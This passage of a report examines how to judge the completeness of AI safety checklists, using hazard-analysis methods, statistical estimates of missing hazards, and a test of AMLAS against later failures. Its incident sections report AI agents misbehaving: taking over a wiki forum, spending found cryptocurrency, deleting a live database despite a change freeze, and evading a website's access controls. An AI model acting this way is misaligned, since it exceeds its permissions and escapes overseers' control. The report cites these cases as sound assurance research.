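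The two studies also show how much a coverage score depends on the list. KITTI contained 26 per cent of the hazards in the first study but 14 of 117, or 12 per cent, in the second, even though the second included a newer KITTI dataset. The score fell because the hazards were chosen differently, not because the images were worse. The second list had fewer overlapping entries, and the analysts wanted each hazard to affect a reasonably large area of an image in which the true distances were known.

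Later work has continued to use the list. The dataset *WildDash* marks which visual hazards each test image contains, so developers can measure how well an algorithm handles each one. By the time of Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), the list had grown to more than 1,000 entries.

However, all seven locations lie on the path from the light source to the algorithm, and none represents the people who collect and label training images. The list is a good reference for judging whether test images are varied enough, but a poor one for judging a whole assurance checklist, because a developer could include every visual hazard and still train the model on wrong labels.

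### Adapting HAZOP and STPA to machine learning

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to the process that produces a model. Its example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. The analysis covers three levels: the whole robot, the development of the model, and the layers inside the network.

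For the robot, the guideword "no" led them to consider a loss of camera data, which could make the robot drift off course. For the development process, they examined steps such as data collection, labelling and the choice of training settings. They redefined some guidewords, so that "more" refers to an amount of data instead of water. They also added others, including "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which means that an attacker has altered the data.

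With these guidewords, the team identified both wrong labels and poisoned training data as problems. Salay and Czarnecki's twelve new requirements mentioned neither. Examining every step of development seems a more reliable way to find such gaps than adapting items from an old standard. But the comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since the team presumably chose the word "perturbed" because it already knew about attacks on training data. A guideword helps analysts check for a known type of problem at every step, but it is less likely to lead them to a type that nobody knows.

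Qi and colleagues illustrated the method on one robot but did not measure how many hazards it finds that another method would miss. They also acknowledge that choosing guidewords is subjective, so two teams may describe the same cause in different words, which makes the two lists harder to match.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon instead adapted STPA into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) by analysing the warning system for premature babies, an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning and a text-to-image service for artists. For the warning system, they identified nine unsafe actions in collecting and processing data, twelve in developing the model and twelve in using it.

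They found that the third step of STPA needed little change, but they made three main adaptations elsewhere. One was to widen the idea of a loss to include harms such as a loss of privacy or diversity. Another was to allow the same component to have different roles. For example, the warning system only gives doctors information if they may ignore it, but it controls part of their work if the hospital requires them to act on its alarms. The diagram has to show which role it has.

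The other adaptation concerns causes. Conventional STPA usually deals with systems whose abilities stay fixed, but a trained model can change after retraining, an update or use for a new purpose. Rismani and colleagues therefore tell analysts to look for changes that outpace the existing safeguards. For example, a new version of the triage system might be accurate enough that nurses stop questioning its ratings, even though the hospital still relies on the nurses to catch its mistakes. A checklist for models with frozen weights could easily omit this hazard.

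### How much methods and teams agree

In the text-to-image study of 2023, Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to the same system at three stages:

| Stage | Failures from FMEA | Unsafe actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but the lists differed. With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter that removes text in other languages might also remove new English words. Because new words often come from marginalised groups, artists from those groups might find that the service doesn't understand them. With STPA, the analysts also found problems between teams. For example, the safety staff might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late. In the FMEA of this stage, the analysts went through the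 filtering steps one by one, and none of those steps included sending the requirements.

The example supports using more than one method, but it provides little evidence about how far two independent analyses would agree, because the same lead author conducted both and could have carried ideas from one to the other. The totals also don't show how many entries the two lists share.

The radiotherapy study has a similar problem. A facilitator wrote the first list of 34 failures, and the whole team then removed two and added four, so one person supplied 32 of the final 36. The facilitator may have found nearly everything, or the others may have stayed close to the list they were given. To tell these explanations apart, the hospital would need two teams that never saw each other's lists. The overlap between those lists could also help estimate how many hazards both teams had missed.

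A short workshop is a poor way to look for items missing from a checklist. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes groups that each analysed a different type of radiotherapy. Because they had little time for discussion, they mainly listed common failures that they knew from routine practice, which are the failures an existing checklist is most likely to cover.

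### Language models as analysts

HAZOP and STPA divide the work into many small questions, which suits language models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that analysts using STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggested that language models could do more of this analysis.

A current language model could answer all 28 HAZOP questions about the triage system within minutes, and the hospital could repeat the exercise with several models. But people would have to check the answers. In the computer vision study, experts had to reject more than half of a carefully prepared list. If a language model proposes 500 hazards and 20 are new and serious, a tired reviewer may miss some of the 20.

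Counting the hazards that a language model proposes is therefore a weak test of its ability as an analyst. Comparing its list with one from human experts is better but, as with defeaters, measures only relative completeness. Researchers could learn more by deleting the flow of outcomes from the hospital's records to the data team, then giving the faulty diagram to language models and human teams. To pass, an analyst would have to ask where the training labels come from, not just fill in the remaining cells correctly.

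### What the diagram leaves out

All these methods systematically cover only what is in the diagram or list that the analysts start from. If a part is missing from it, the analysts won't apply any guidewords to that part, and the finished table will have no blank cell to show the omission.

In the underwater robot study, for example, labelling did not appear in the team's diagram of how the robot works, because it takes place long before the robot enters the water. The team found the hazard of wrong labels only because it also analysed the development process. A team that analysed only the diagram could have checked every box without considering labels.

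The insulin pump example shows that the hazards an analysis can find depend on what the model of the system includes. Rismani and colleagues first drew a diagram containing the learning algorithm, the pump, the glucose monitor and the patient, and found 17 unsafe actions, all of which concerned too much or too little insulin. When they drew another diagram that included doctors and caregivers, they found problems that the first could not have shown, such as a doctor prescribing the device to an unsuitable patient or a caregiver failing to step in.

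The diagram of how doctors would use the warning system leaves out nurses and parents for simplicity, although both would probably be involved. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but an analysis based on the diagram could miss hazards that involve these people, such as a nurse silencing repeated alarms before the doctor sees them.

The level of detail also affects how many hazards analysts find. Yousefinezhadi, Jannesar Nobari and colleagues (2016), in *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, applied FMEA in two Tehran hospitals. They identified 378 possible failures from 180 activities in one and 184 from 99 in the other, or about two per activity. At that rate, leaving 20 activities off the first hospital's list would have removed about 40 failures. The length of a hazard list is therefore weak evidence that it is complete, since it may mainly reflect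 how finely the analysts divided the work.

Analysts can check the diagram against the actual work before they rely on it. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams each analyse the use of the same two antibiotics. They compared the teams' process maps with observations of the work, and the teams' lists of failures with the hospital's incident reports. People observing the triage system might see ambulance crews phone ahead to ask how the model will rate a patient, and then drive to another hospital if the answer is "not urgent". The analysts could then add the crews to the diagram and apply the guidewords again.

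Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their results. It would also help if each of them drew the diagram separately, because people who all start from one person's drawing may find different hazards in it but will probably all miss whatever it leaves out. For the triage system, the hospital could ask a nurse, a member of the data team and a former patient to each draw what happens after someone arrives. The former patient is the most likely to include the journey home.

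## Estimating how many failure classes are missing

If two teams analyse the same system independently, the overlap between their lists of hazards is evidence of how many hazards both teams missed. If the lists mostly match, the teams have probably found most of the hazards, and the number missed is probably higher the less the lists overlap. Biologists use the same reasoning, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count in full.

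### Counting from the overlap

Suppose two teams analyse the hospital triage system. The first lists 30 hazards, the second lists 24, and 18 hazards are on both lists. The second team therefore found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it was equally likely to find any other hazard, its 24 are also about 60 per cent of the total, so the total is about 40. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

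N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of hazards on both. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so about four are missing, though the calculation can't be used to identify them.

The formula tends to overestimate slightly when the lists are short, and it fails if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

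N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 31 × 25 / 19 − 1 ≈ 39.8

The correction makes little difference here, but a small change in the overlap would change the estimate a lot. With 15 shared hazards instead of 18, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 48, and the estimated number missing would rise from four to nine.

### Analysts with the same training

The estimate assumes that a hazard on the first list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second. Two analysts who learned their trade from the same standard will break this assumption, because both will tend to find the hazards it mentions. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which the standard mentions 50. Each analyst finds 80 per cent of those 50 and 20 per cent of the rest:

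| | In the standard | Not in the standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Each analyst finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both analysts find | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| At least one analyst finds | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| Neither analyst finds | 2 | 32 | 34 |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The analysts have found 66 hazards, so they would conclude that about 8 are missing, when 34 actually are. Nearly all of the missing hazards are ones the standard does not mention.

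If neither analyst looked beyond the standard, each would list 40 hazards, with 32 in common, and the estimate would be exactly 50. That is the correct number of hazards in the standard, but it leaves out the 50 outside it. Checklists adapted from one source standard have much the same problem, so a large overlap between them is as weak a sign of completeness as a high coverage score.

Even analysts with nothing in common can produce lists that overlap too much, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Any analyst would notice that the triage computer might crash, but few would think of the patients who went home. The easy hazards appear on both lists and make the search look more thorough than it was.

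Other errors make the estimate too high. If one team concentrates on the data and the other on the nurses, their lists will hardly overlap even if both are excellent. The overlap is also undercounted if the teams describe the same hazard in different words and nobody notices the match. The two hospital teams that analysed the use of the same two antibiotics each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Taken at face value, these counts give a total of about 147 failures, of which the teams found 83 and missed about 64. If 10 more pairs were really the same failure under different names, the total would fall to about 93 and the number missed to about 20.

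### Trials on software inspections

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents whose defects they already knew. In an early version from the 1970s, they planted artificial defects in a program and counted how many the testers found. If the testers found 80 per cent of the planted defects, they had presumably found about 80 per cent of the real ones. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, so the method overestimates the share of real defects found.

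In 1992, Eick and colleagues used lists from separate inspectors instead of planted defects. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), they applied the method to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they did, but this is weak support, because an inspector's sense of how many defects remain may have the same gaps as the inspector's list.

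Briand, El Emam and colleagues ran a better test in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997). Software professionals at NASA had separately inspected requirements documents with known defects, such as a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 defects. Briand and colleagues compared the estimates from every possible group of two inspectors, every group of three, and so on, with the true number of defects.

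With fewer than four inspectors, no formula was accurate enough. One of the better formulas for groups of three had a typical error above 27 per cent. With four or more inspectors, the best formulas had typical errors of 5 to 16 per cent. Most estimates were too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and attribute them to assumptions that software development does not fully satisfy.

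Briand and colleagues recommend a formula called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it is

N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

where k is the number of inspectors, D is the number of different defects they found, and f₁ is the number that only one inspector found. If four people find 36 hazards in the triage system and 12 of these are on only one list, the estimate is 36 + 12 × 3/4 = 45. A large number of hazards with a single finder suggests that others have had none.

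The trial may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. For some of the documents, the known defects were those found later in development, so the "true" number left out any defect that nobody ever noticed. Requirements documents are also easier to search than a hospital, because all the defects are somewhere in the text.

Wohlin and colleagues correct the underestimates with a factor based on experience. This is sensible for a company that has inspected many similar documents, but the first team to analyse a new kind of AI system has no such experience. That team could at least arrange four or more separate analyses, which would cost more than the usual single workshop but also produce a longer list.

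*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to crowdtesting, in which many outside workers test the same software. It uses the overlap between successive samples of their reports to predict the total number of bugs.

### How many hazards people find in industry

Measurements from industry suggest that ordinary hazard analyses miss many hazards. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* examined method statements, which describe how workers will do a job safely, from three British projects. It measured the share of hazards the writers identified out of those they should have identified, given what people knew at the time.

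| Project | Highest level of hazard identification |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 89.9% |
| Railway | 72.8% |
| Railway and general construction | 66.5% |

At most 6.7 per cent of the method statements listed every hazard they should have. This figure can be low even when the average share of hazards identified is high. For example, a writer who has a 90 per cent chance of noticing each hazard, independently of the others, will find all 25 hazards on a job only about 7 per cent of the time.

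These rates measure relative completeness in an old industry, where people know fairly well what can go wrong. Nobody has an equally good reference for a new kind of machine-learning system.

Experts who find the same hazards can also disagree about how serious they are. Risø National Laboratory (2002) helped coordinate a European project in which seven teams separately analysed the same ammonia store. Teams that ranked dangerous scenarios partly by probability could rank them very differently from teams that did not. Two teams with identical lists of hazards might therefore write different checklists, because each would write objectives only for the hazards it considered serious.

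### Estimating from incidents

Assessors can also use incident records to estimate how many failure classes are missing, without analysts' lists. Suppose a hospital group has recorded 200 incidents involving its triage models and sorted them into 40 failure classes. Some classes have dozens of incidents, but 12 have only one and 6 have two.

The Good-Turing estimate, which dates from 1953 in its published form, gives the chance that the next incident will belong to a class that is not yet on the list:

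P = f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

Here f₁ is the number of classes with one incident and n is the number of incidents. This works because if we set aside each of the 200 incidents in turn and treated it as the newest, 12 of them would belong to a class not found among the other 199.

Among the next 50 incidents, the hospitals should therefore expect about three that fit none of the existing classes. This estimate is rough. Because so few classes have only one recorded incident, a standard approximation puts the true chance that an incident fits no existing class between about 1 and 11 per cent. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, and a new kind of incident that occurs once in a thousand incidents could be worse than all the others together.

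The general formula in *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) also covers listed classes with few incidents. The chance that the next incident belongs to a class with exactly one so far is 2 × f₂ / n, where f₂ is the number of classes with two incidents. In the example, this is 2 × 6 / 200, or another 6 per cent. About 12 per cent of future incidents should therefore belong to classes that the hospitals have seen at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops a similar measure for deployed machine learning, on the reasoning that a situation can appear in the data too rarely for a model to handle it reliably.

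The Chao1 formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of classes:

S ≥ S_seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 40 + 144 / 12 = 52

The hospitals should therefore assume that at least 12 classes are missing. The formula follows from the probabilities of rare events. If a class causes λ incidents on average over the period, its chances of causing none, one or two are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. For any one class, the square of the chance of one incident equals twice the product of the chances of none and two. When these chances are summed over classes that differ in frequency, the square of the total for one incident is at most twice the product of the totals for none and two. Rearranging this gives a minimum for the number of classes with no incidents.

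There is no corresponding maximum. Suppose 1,000 further classes existed, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing any given incident. Together they would most likely have caused none of the 200 incidents, so both estimates would not change, even though there would be more than 1,000 classes.

### Rare events on the road

Makers of automated cars face this problem on a large scale. ISO 21448, the standard on harm from systems that work as designed, calls for them to consider scenarios that are both unsafe and unknown. According to DEEL's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is original because it deals with such scenarios explicitly. Engineers look for events that expose a weakness. When they find one, they correct the weakness, add the event to a catalogue and continue testing.

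*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this may never produce enough confidence if the dangerous events have a heavy tail, meaning that many kinds of event are each very rare but together fairly common. For example, one hypothetical fleet of cars might be vulnerable to 10 kinds of event that each occur once per 100,000 miles, and another to 10,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 million miles. Both fleets would meet a dangerous event about once every 10,000 miles.

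After 10 million miles of testing, the first fleet has met each of its ten kinds of dangerous event about 100 times, and its engineers can correct all ten. The second has met about a tenth of its 10,000 kinds. Even if its engineers correct all of these, it will meet dangerous events only about 10 per cent less often.

The Good-Turing estimate would distinguish the two fleets. In the first, every kind of event would have occurred more than once, so the chance that the next event is of a new kind would be close to zero. In the second, about 900 of some 1,000 events would be the only one of their kind, which gives a chance of about 90 per cent. The second fleet's engineers would then know that extending their catalogue one event at a time would achieve little. They would need protection that works without recognising the event, such as slowing down whenever the sensors disagree, as well as monitoring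 after the cars go on sale.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have argued about missing hazards for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, estimated the probability and consequences of reactor accidents. It used event trees, which follow an initial fault through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its components. The resulting estimates include only the accidents that the analysts put into the trees.

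After criticism from Congress and elsewhere, the NRC appointed a review group. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the method sound and a great advance, but they were certain that the study had understated its margins of error. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" in constructing such trees. In their view, analysts need instead to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk.

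The group defined a significant omission as one that would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Asking whether the list has any significant omissions is much more useful than asking whether it is complete, since one missing accident may matter more than a thousand others. No accident sequence identified in the three years after the study had turned out to be that important. American reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, during which early signs of a major omission might have appeared. The only possible sign was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

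Some members concluded that unidentified accidents would at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. His objection is strong because several hundred years without a meltdown show only that meltdowns are not very common. Any claim that they are much rarer than that depends on the analysis, and therefore on its completeness.

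In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission accepted the group's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, and it withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It still supported wider use of the method, for example to compare designs, because an omission that affects both designs equally distorts a comparison less than a total.

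Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The plant lost its normal supply of cooling water to the steam generators, a valve stuck open and let reactor coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to disturbances to normal operation, small coolant leaks and human error, which were all important sources of risk in the study. All three were on the list, so even a perfect estimate of what was missing from it would not have helped.

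The current *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines completeness uncertainty as uncertainty from risk contributors that the model leaves out, whether known or unknown. The known ones may include earthquakes that a plant has not modelled, contributions its analysts judged negligible, and factors such as ageing or the quality of management that experts do not agree on how to represent.

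A plant can handle a known omission by extending its model or by doing a bounding analysis, which is a calculation that uses a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The developers of a runway-sign reader could do the same. Suppose the reader misses 1 per cent of signs in tests without snow, and 1 sign in 200 appears in falling snow. If the developers assume that it misses every sign in snow, the overall miss rate rises to only about 1.5 per cent. They can then decide whether the aircraft would be safe at that rate.

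Nobody can do this calculation for a condition they have not thought of. For unknown omissions, Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins, and on monitoring and correction once the plant is running, rather than trying to estimate how many contributors are missing. That seems right for reactors, because a Good-Turing estimate needs hundreds of incidents and serious accidents are too rare to provide them.

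### When the model, the reports or the classes change

All these estimates assume that the future will resemble the period the data came from. Capture-recapture requires a fixed population, which is reasonable when several inspectors read the same document in the same week, but a trained model may change between analyses. If the hospitals let a new version of the triage model order blood tests, it can order the wrong test or delay a patient who needs none, and neither failure was possible before.

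The 6 per cent estimate would not cover these new failures. If they cause 10 per cent of incidents with the new version and everything else stays the same, the chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen class is 10 per cent plus 6 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent, or 15.4 per cent. But nobody can know the 10 per cent figure until incidents with the new version have occurred. The old estimate therefore becomes unreliable when a new capability is added, which is when the hospitals most want an estimate.

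The Good-Turing estimate also requires something close to a random sample of incidents. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that, for training data, the observed examples can show how much is unseen if they are a random sample of the whole. But people report incidents selectively. Suppose a newspaper story about one familiar failure prompts staff to report 100 more cases of it. The hospitals then have 300 incidents and still 12 classes with one each, so the estimate falls from 6 to 4 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about the missing classes.

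Some failures may never enter the records. The patients whom the triage model wrongly sent home with minor complaints looked like successes, so their class has no recorded incidents and doesn't affect f₁ or f₂. The estimate may still miss such a class even if the hospitals collect many more incidents.

The results also depend on where people draw the boundaries between classes:

| Way of sorting the same 200 incidents | Classes | With one incident | With two incidents | Chance the next is new | Minimum number of classes |
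|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad classes | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1% | 16 |
| Original classes | 40 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 52 |
| Every incident in its own class | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | No result |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but for judging a checklist it is best to group incidents by their cause and the kind of check that would find them. Whoever sorts the incidents should settle the sorting rules before calculating anything, and a second person should independently sort a sample.

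### Using the estimates

If four careful analyses of the triage system suggest that a quarter of the hazards are missing, and rechecking the wording shows that no two analyses described the same hazard differently, the hospital should keep searching. A low estimate deserves less trust than a high one, because analysts' shared training and easily found hazards both make the search look more complete than it is.

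The estimates can also show when something has changed. If the hospitals expect about three new kinds of incident among the next 50 and find ten, the model, its use or the reporting has probably changed, and they should review the checklist. This requires them to keep the same classes throughout, since a change in the sorting could otherwise look like a change in the system.

The individual entries behind an estimate are also useful, because hazards that only one analyst found show where the others were not looking. If three of these came from the same nurse and concerned the night shift, the hospital has good reason to ask more people who work at night.

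A third list from a different kind of source can test an estimate. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, used this design at a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs to compare the results of two hazard analysis methods with each other and with risks identified retrospectively. In the triage example, the two teams believed they had found 36 of 40 hazards, or 90 per cent. Suppose staff interviews and old complaints reveal 20 hazards, and only 12 of these are among the 36. This suggests that the teams found about 60 per cent of all hazards, which would put the total at about 60 and the number missing at about 24. Eight of those 24 are now known, and the hospital can check them against its objectives.

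## Testing a checklist against later failures

Staff interviews and old complaints can reveal hazards that a team of analysts missed, but the people who wrote a checklist may already have known about those complaints. Failures that come to light after publication are a fairer test, because nobody could have written an item to fit them.

### The dated-list test

An assessor first chooses one dated version of the checklist, such as version 1 of AMLAS from February 2021. Later versions don't count, since their compilers may have added items in response to failures. The assessor then collects failures that became known after that date and groups those with the same cause, so that fifty reports of one fault count once. Two people separately judge each failure, with three possible outcomes. Suppose the runway-sign reader misses weathered signs:

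| Outcome | What the checklist might contain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed: an activity that the checklist requires would have exposed the failure | "Test the reader on photographs of worn and faded signs" | Find out whether the team skipped the activity or did it badly |
| Named only: an item mentions the topic, but its activity would not have exposed the failure | "Use representative test images", which a team might meet with clean signs | Make the item stricter |
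| Missing: no item applies | Nothing about test images | Write a new item |

The date people learned of a failure matters more than the date it happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases from June 2026 that OpenAI published in October. OpenAI itself learned of three of them only in August or September, so nobody compiling a checklist in July could have used those three.

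The judges should consider only what a checklist requires. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for required elements and include notes and examples only to clarify them. The advice to consider whether people will trust the component too much is in a note, so a team could ignore it and still follow the method.

The judges must also work separately. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the paper rightly gives no figure for agreement.

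If two judges do work separately, the assessor can correct their agreement for luck. Suppose they judge 40 failures:

| | Revealed | Named only | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Second judge | 14 | 18 | 8 |

They give the same verdict on 28 of the 40. If they had handed out these verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about (10 × 14 + 20 × 18 + 10 × 8) / 40 = 14.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining cases on which they agree:

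κ = (28 − 14.5) / (40 − 14.5) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.53, the judges disagree often enough that the assessor should look at the 12 disputed failures before quoting a score. Many of the disputes will probably involve the same few vaguely worded items.

### Hindsight and blind coding

Once people know what went wrong, almost any broad checklist item seems to cover it. For example, AMLAS requires developers to consider erroneous inputs that arise from the complexity of the operating environment. A judge who knows that a sticker made a model miss a sign can easily imagine a team reading that requirement and thinking of stickers. Before the failure, the team might have thought only of rain, glare and dirty lenses.

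The best protection against hindsight is to have an engineer who hasn't heard of the failure write a test plan, using the checklist and a description of the system as it was before the failure. A judge who knows about the failure then decides whether the plan would have exposed it. This takes much longer than reading the checklist, and it works badly for famous failures because the engineer will recognise them.

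An easier check measures how generous the judges are. The assessor removes the only item about labels from a copy of the checklist, then asks the judges whether any remaining item would have revealed each of 20 failures caused by wrong labels, mixed in with other failures. If they say yes for 6 of the 20, they are giving credit for activities that the list doesn't require.

The assessor can use this result to correct a score. Suppose the same judges decide that the full checklist would have revealed 60 per cent of later failures. If they recognise every real match and also credit 30 per cent of the failures that have none, the true share *c* satisfies

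0.60 = c + 0.30 × (1 − c)

which gives about 43 per cent. The correction is rough, because judges may be more generous about some topics than others.

### Where to find later failures

The AI Incident Database is the usual starting point. Volunteers edit it, anyone can submit a report, and it covers harm and near harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. The database offers several systems of categories, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. An assessor who filters by category will therefore miss unlabelled incidents.

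The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but the monitor also includes hazards, according to Kumar and colleagues. A failure that no journalist covers is unlikely to appear there, and neither source is likely to contain a fault that a company found and fixed privately.

Developers' own disclosures fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or worrying ways. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June. These reports can include details that outsiders rarely get, such as a model's written reasoning. In one case, an agent questioned whether it had permission to spend money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, then decided it did.

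But the company chooses which cases to publish. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) covers the takeover of a German wiki forum by OpenAI's agents, which Reuters, not OpenAI, made public. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may be trivial or repeat the same fault, but the 19 cases are clearly a small selection.

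Developers can also search for failures in ordinary use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. This should work well when users complain, but it would miss the cases where the invented triage model sent patients home, because those patients had no reason to think the model was wrong.

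Using several sources helps, but an assessor should record where each failure came from. If a checklist does well on failures from the news and badly on those from developers, its average score across all the failures would depend mainly on how many of each the assessor happened to collect.

### AMLAS and six later failures

Six failures from 2025 and 2026 show how the test works on AMLAS version 1. They don't measure how good AMLAS is, because they are hand-picked and the verdicts come from a single reading.

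- In October 2025, an AI gun detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's crisp packet for a weapon. Staff who reviewed the image cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and reported it, and armed police handcuffed the student.
- In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in its driverless taxis because some had driven past stopped school buses.
- In October 2026, 14 per cent of the answers that seven chatbots gave about voting logistics in the United States were wrong or outdated, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.
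- Families sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, over the deaths of users who were minors.
- In July 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.
- In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

| Failure | Within AMLAS's scope? | Closest requirement | Verdict |
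|---|---|---|---|
| Gun detector's false alarm | Yes | Test each safety requirement on data that the developers have not seen | Revealed |
| Taxis passing school buses | Probably | Test the whole system in scenarios it may meet in service | Disputed |
| Wrong voting information | No | Monitor whether the assumptions behind the model still hold | Named only |
| Harm to minors | No | None | Missing |
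| Deleted database | No | Predict erroneous outputs and design the system to tolerate them | Named only |
| Evaded access controls | No | Test the integrated system in a controlled setting | Named only |

The gun detector is the kind of component York designed AMLAS for. If the school's safety analysis had identified false alarms as dangerous, AMLAS would have required the developers to set a limit on them and test it at least once. Tests with phones, umbrellas and snack packets would soon have produced false alarms. But what happened to the student also depended on a message that didn't reach the principal. AMLAS leaves that failure to the safety case for the whole system, so anyone judging the checklist should record it separately.

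The school bus failure is harder to classify. AMLAS requires scenarios that represent what the car may encounter, and stopped school buses are common on American roads. One judge could reasonably say that the required tests would have exposed the problem, but another could reply that a team might meet the requirement by testing ten buses and passing every test. An engineer who had not heard of the recall could help settle this by writing the scenarios, which would show how many buses the requirement leads people to test. The failure may also lie in conventional code that decides when to drive on, which AMLAS would not cover.

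The other four failures involve generative models or agents, so they are outside AMLAS's scope, but they show what would happen if a company used the list for such systems. For example, the list would require a chatbot's developers to monitor their assumptions, but they might never write down the assumption that voting rules stay the same after training. For the government website, the closest requirement applies only after developers have integrated the model into a system. A classifier can do little harm during training, but an agent with internet access can do more, so an extension of AMLAS to agents would need a similar item for earlier stages.

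AMLAS would have revealed one or both of the two failures that are probably in scope (50 or 100 per cent), which is 17 or 33 per cent of all six. An assessor should publish both pairs of figures, because the first is fairer to the compilers of AMLAS and the second is more relevant to someone thinking of using it for a chatbot. If only the first pair were published, a compiler could protect a checklist's score by narrowing its scope after each failure it missed.

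### Studies that match incidents to lists

Researchers have matched incidents to lists on a much larger scale, though usually to answer different questions. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared 869 recorded incidents with the risks that developers describe in model documentation and the risks in the MIT repository. They used a language model to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into categories.

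| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | Not compared here | 27% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The figures on malicious use are a good reason to check whether a developer's list covers fraud adequately. But a category's share of the list doesn't measure coverage, because a single strict objective could prevent more fraud than forty vague ones. Rao and colleagues also defend the researchers' interest in social and economic harm, because such harm develops slowly and journalists are less likely to report it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) likewise lists reporting bias as a limitation of studying recorded incidents.

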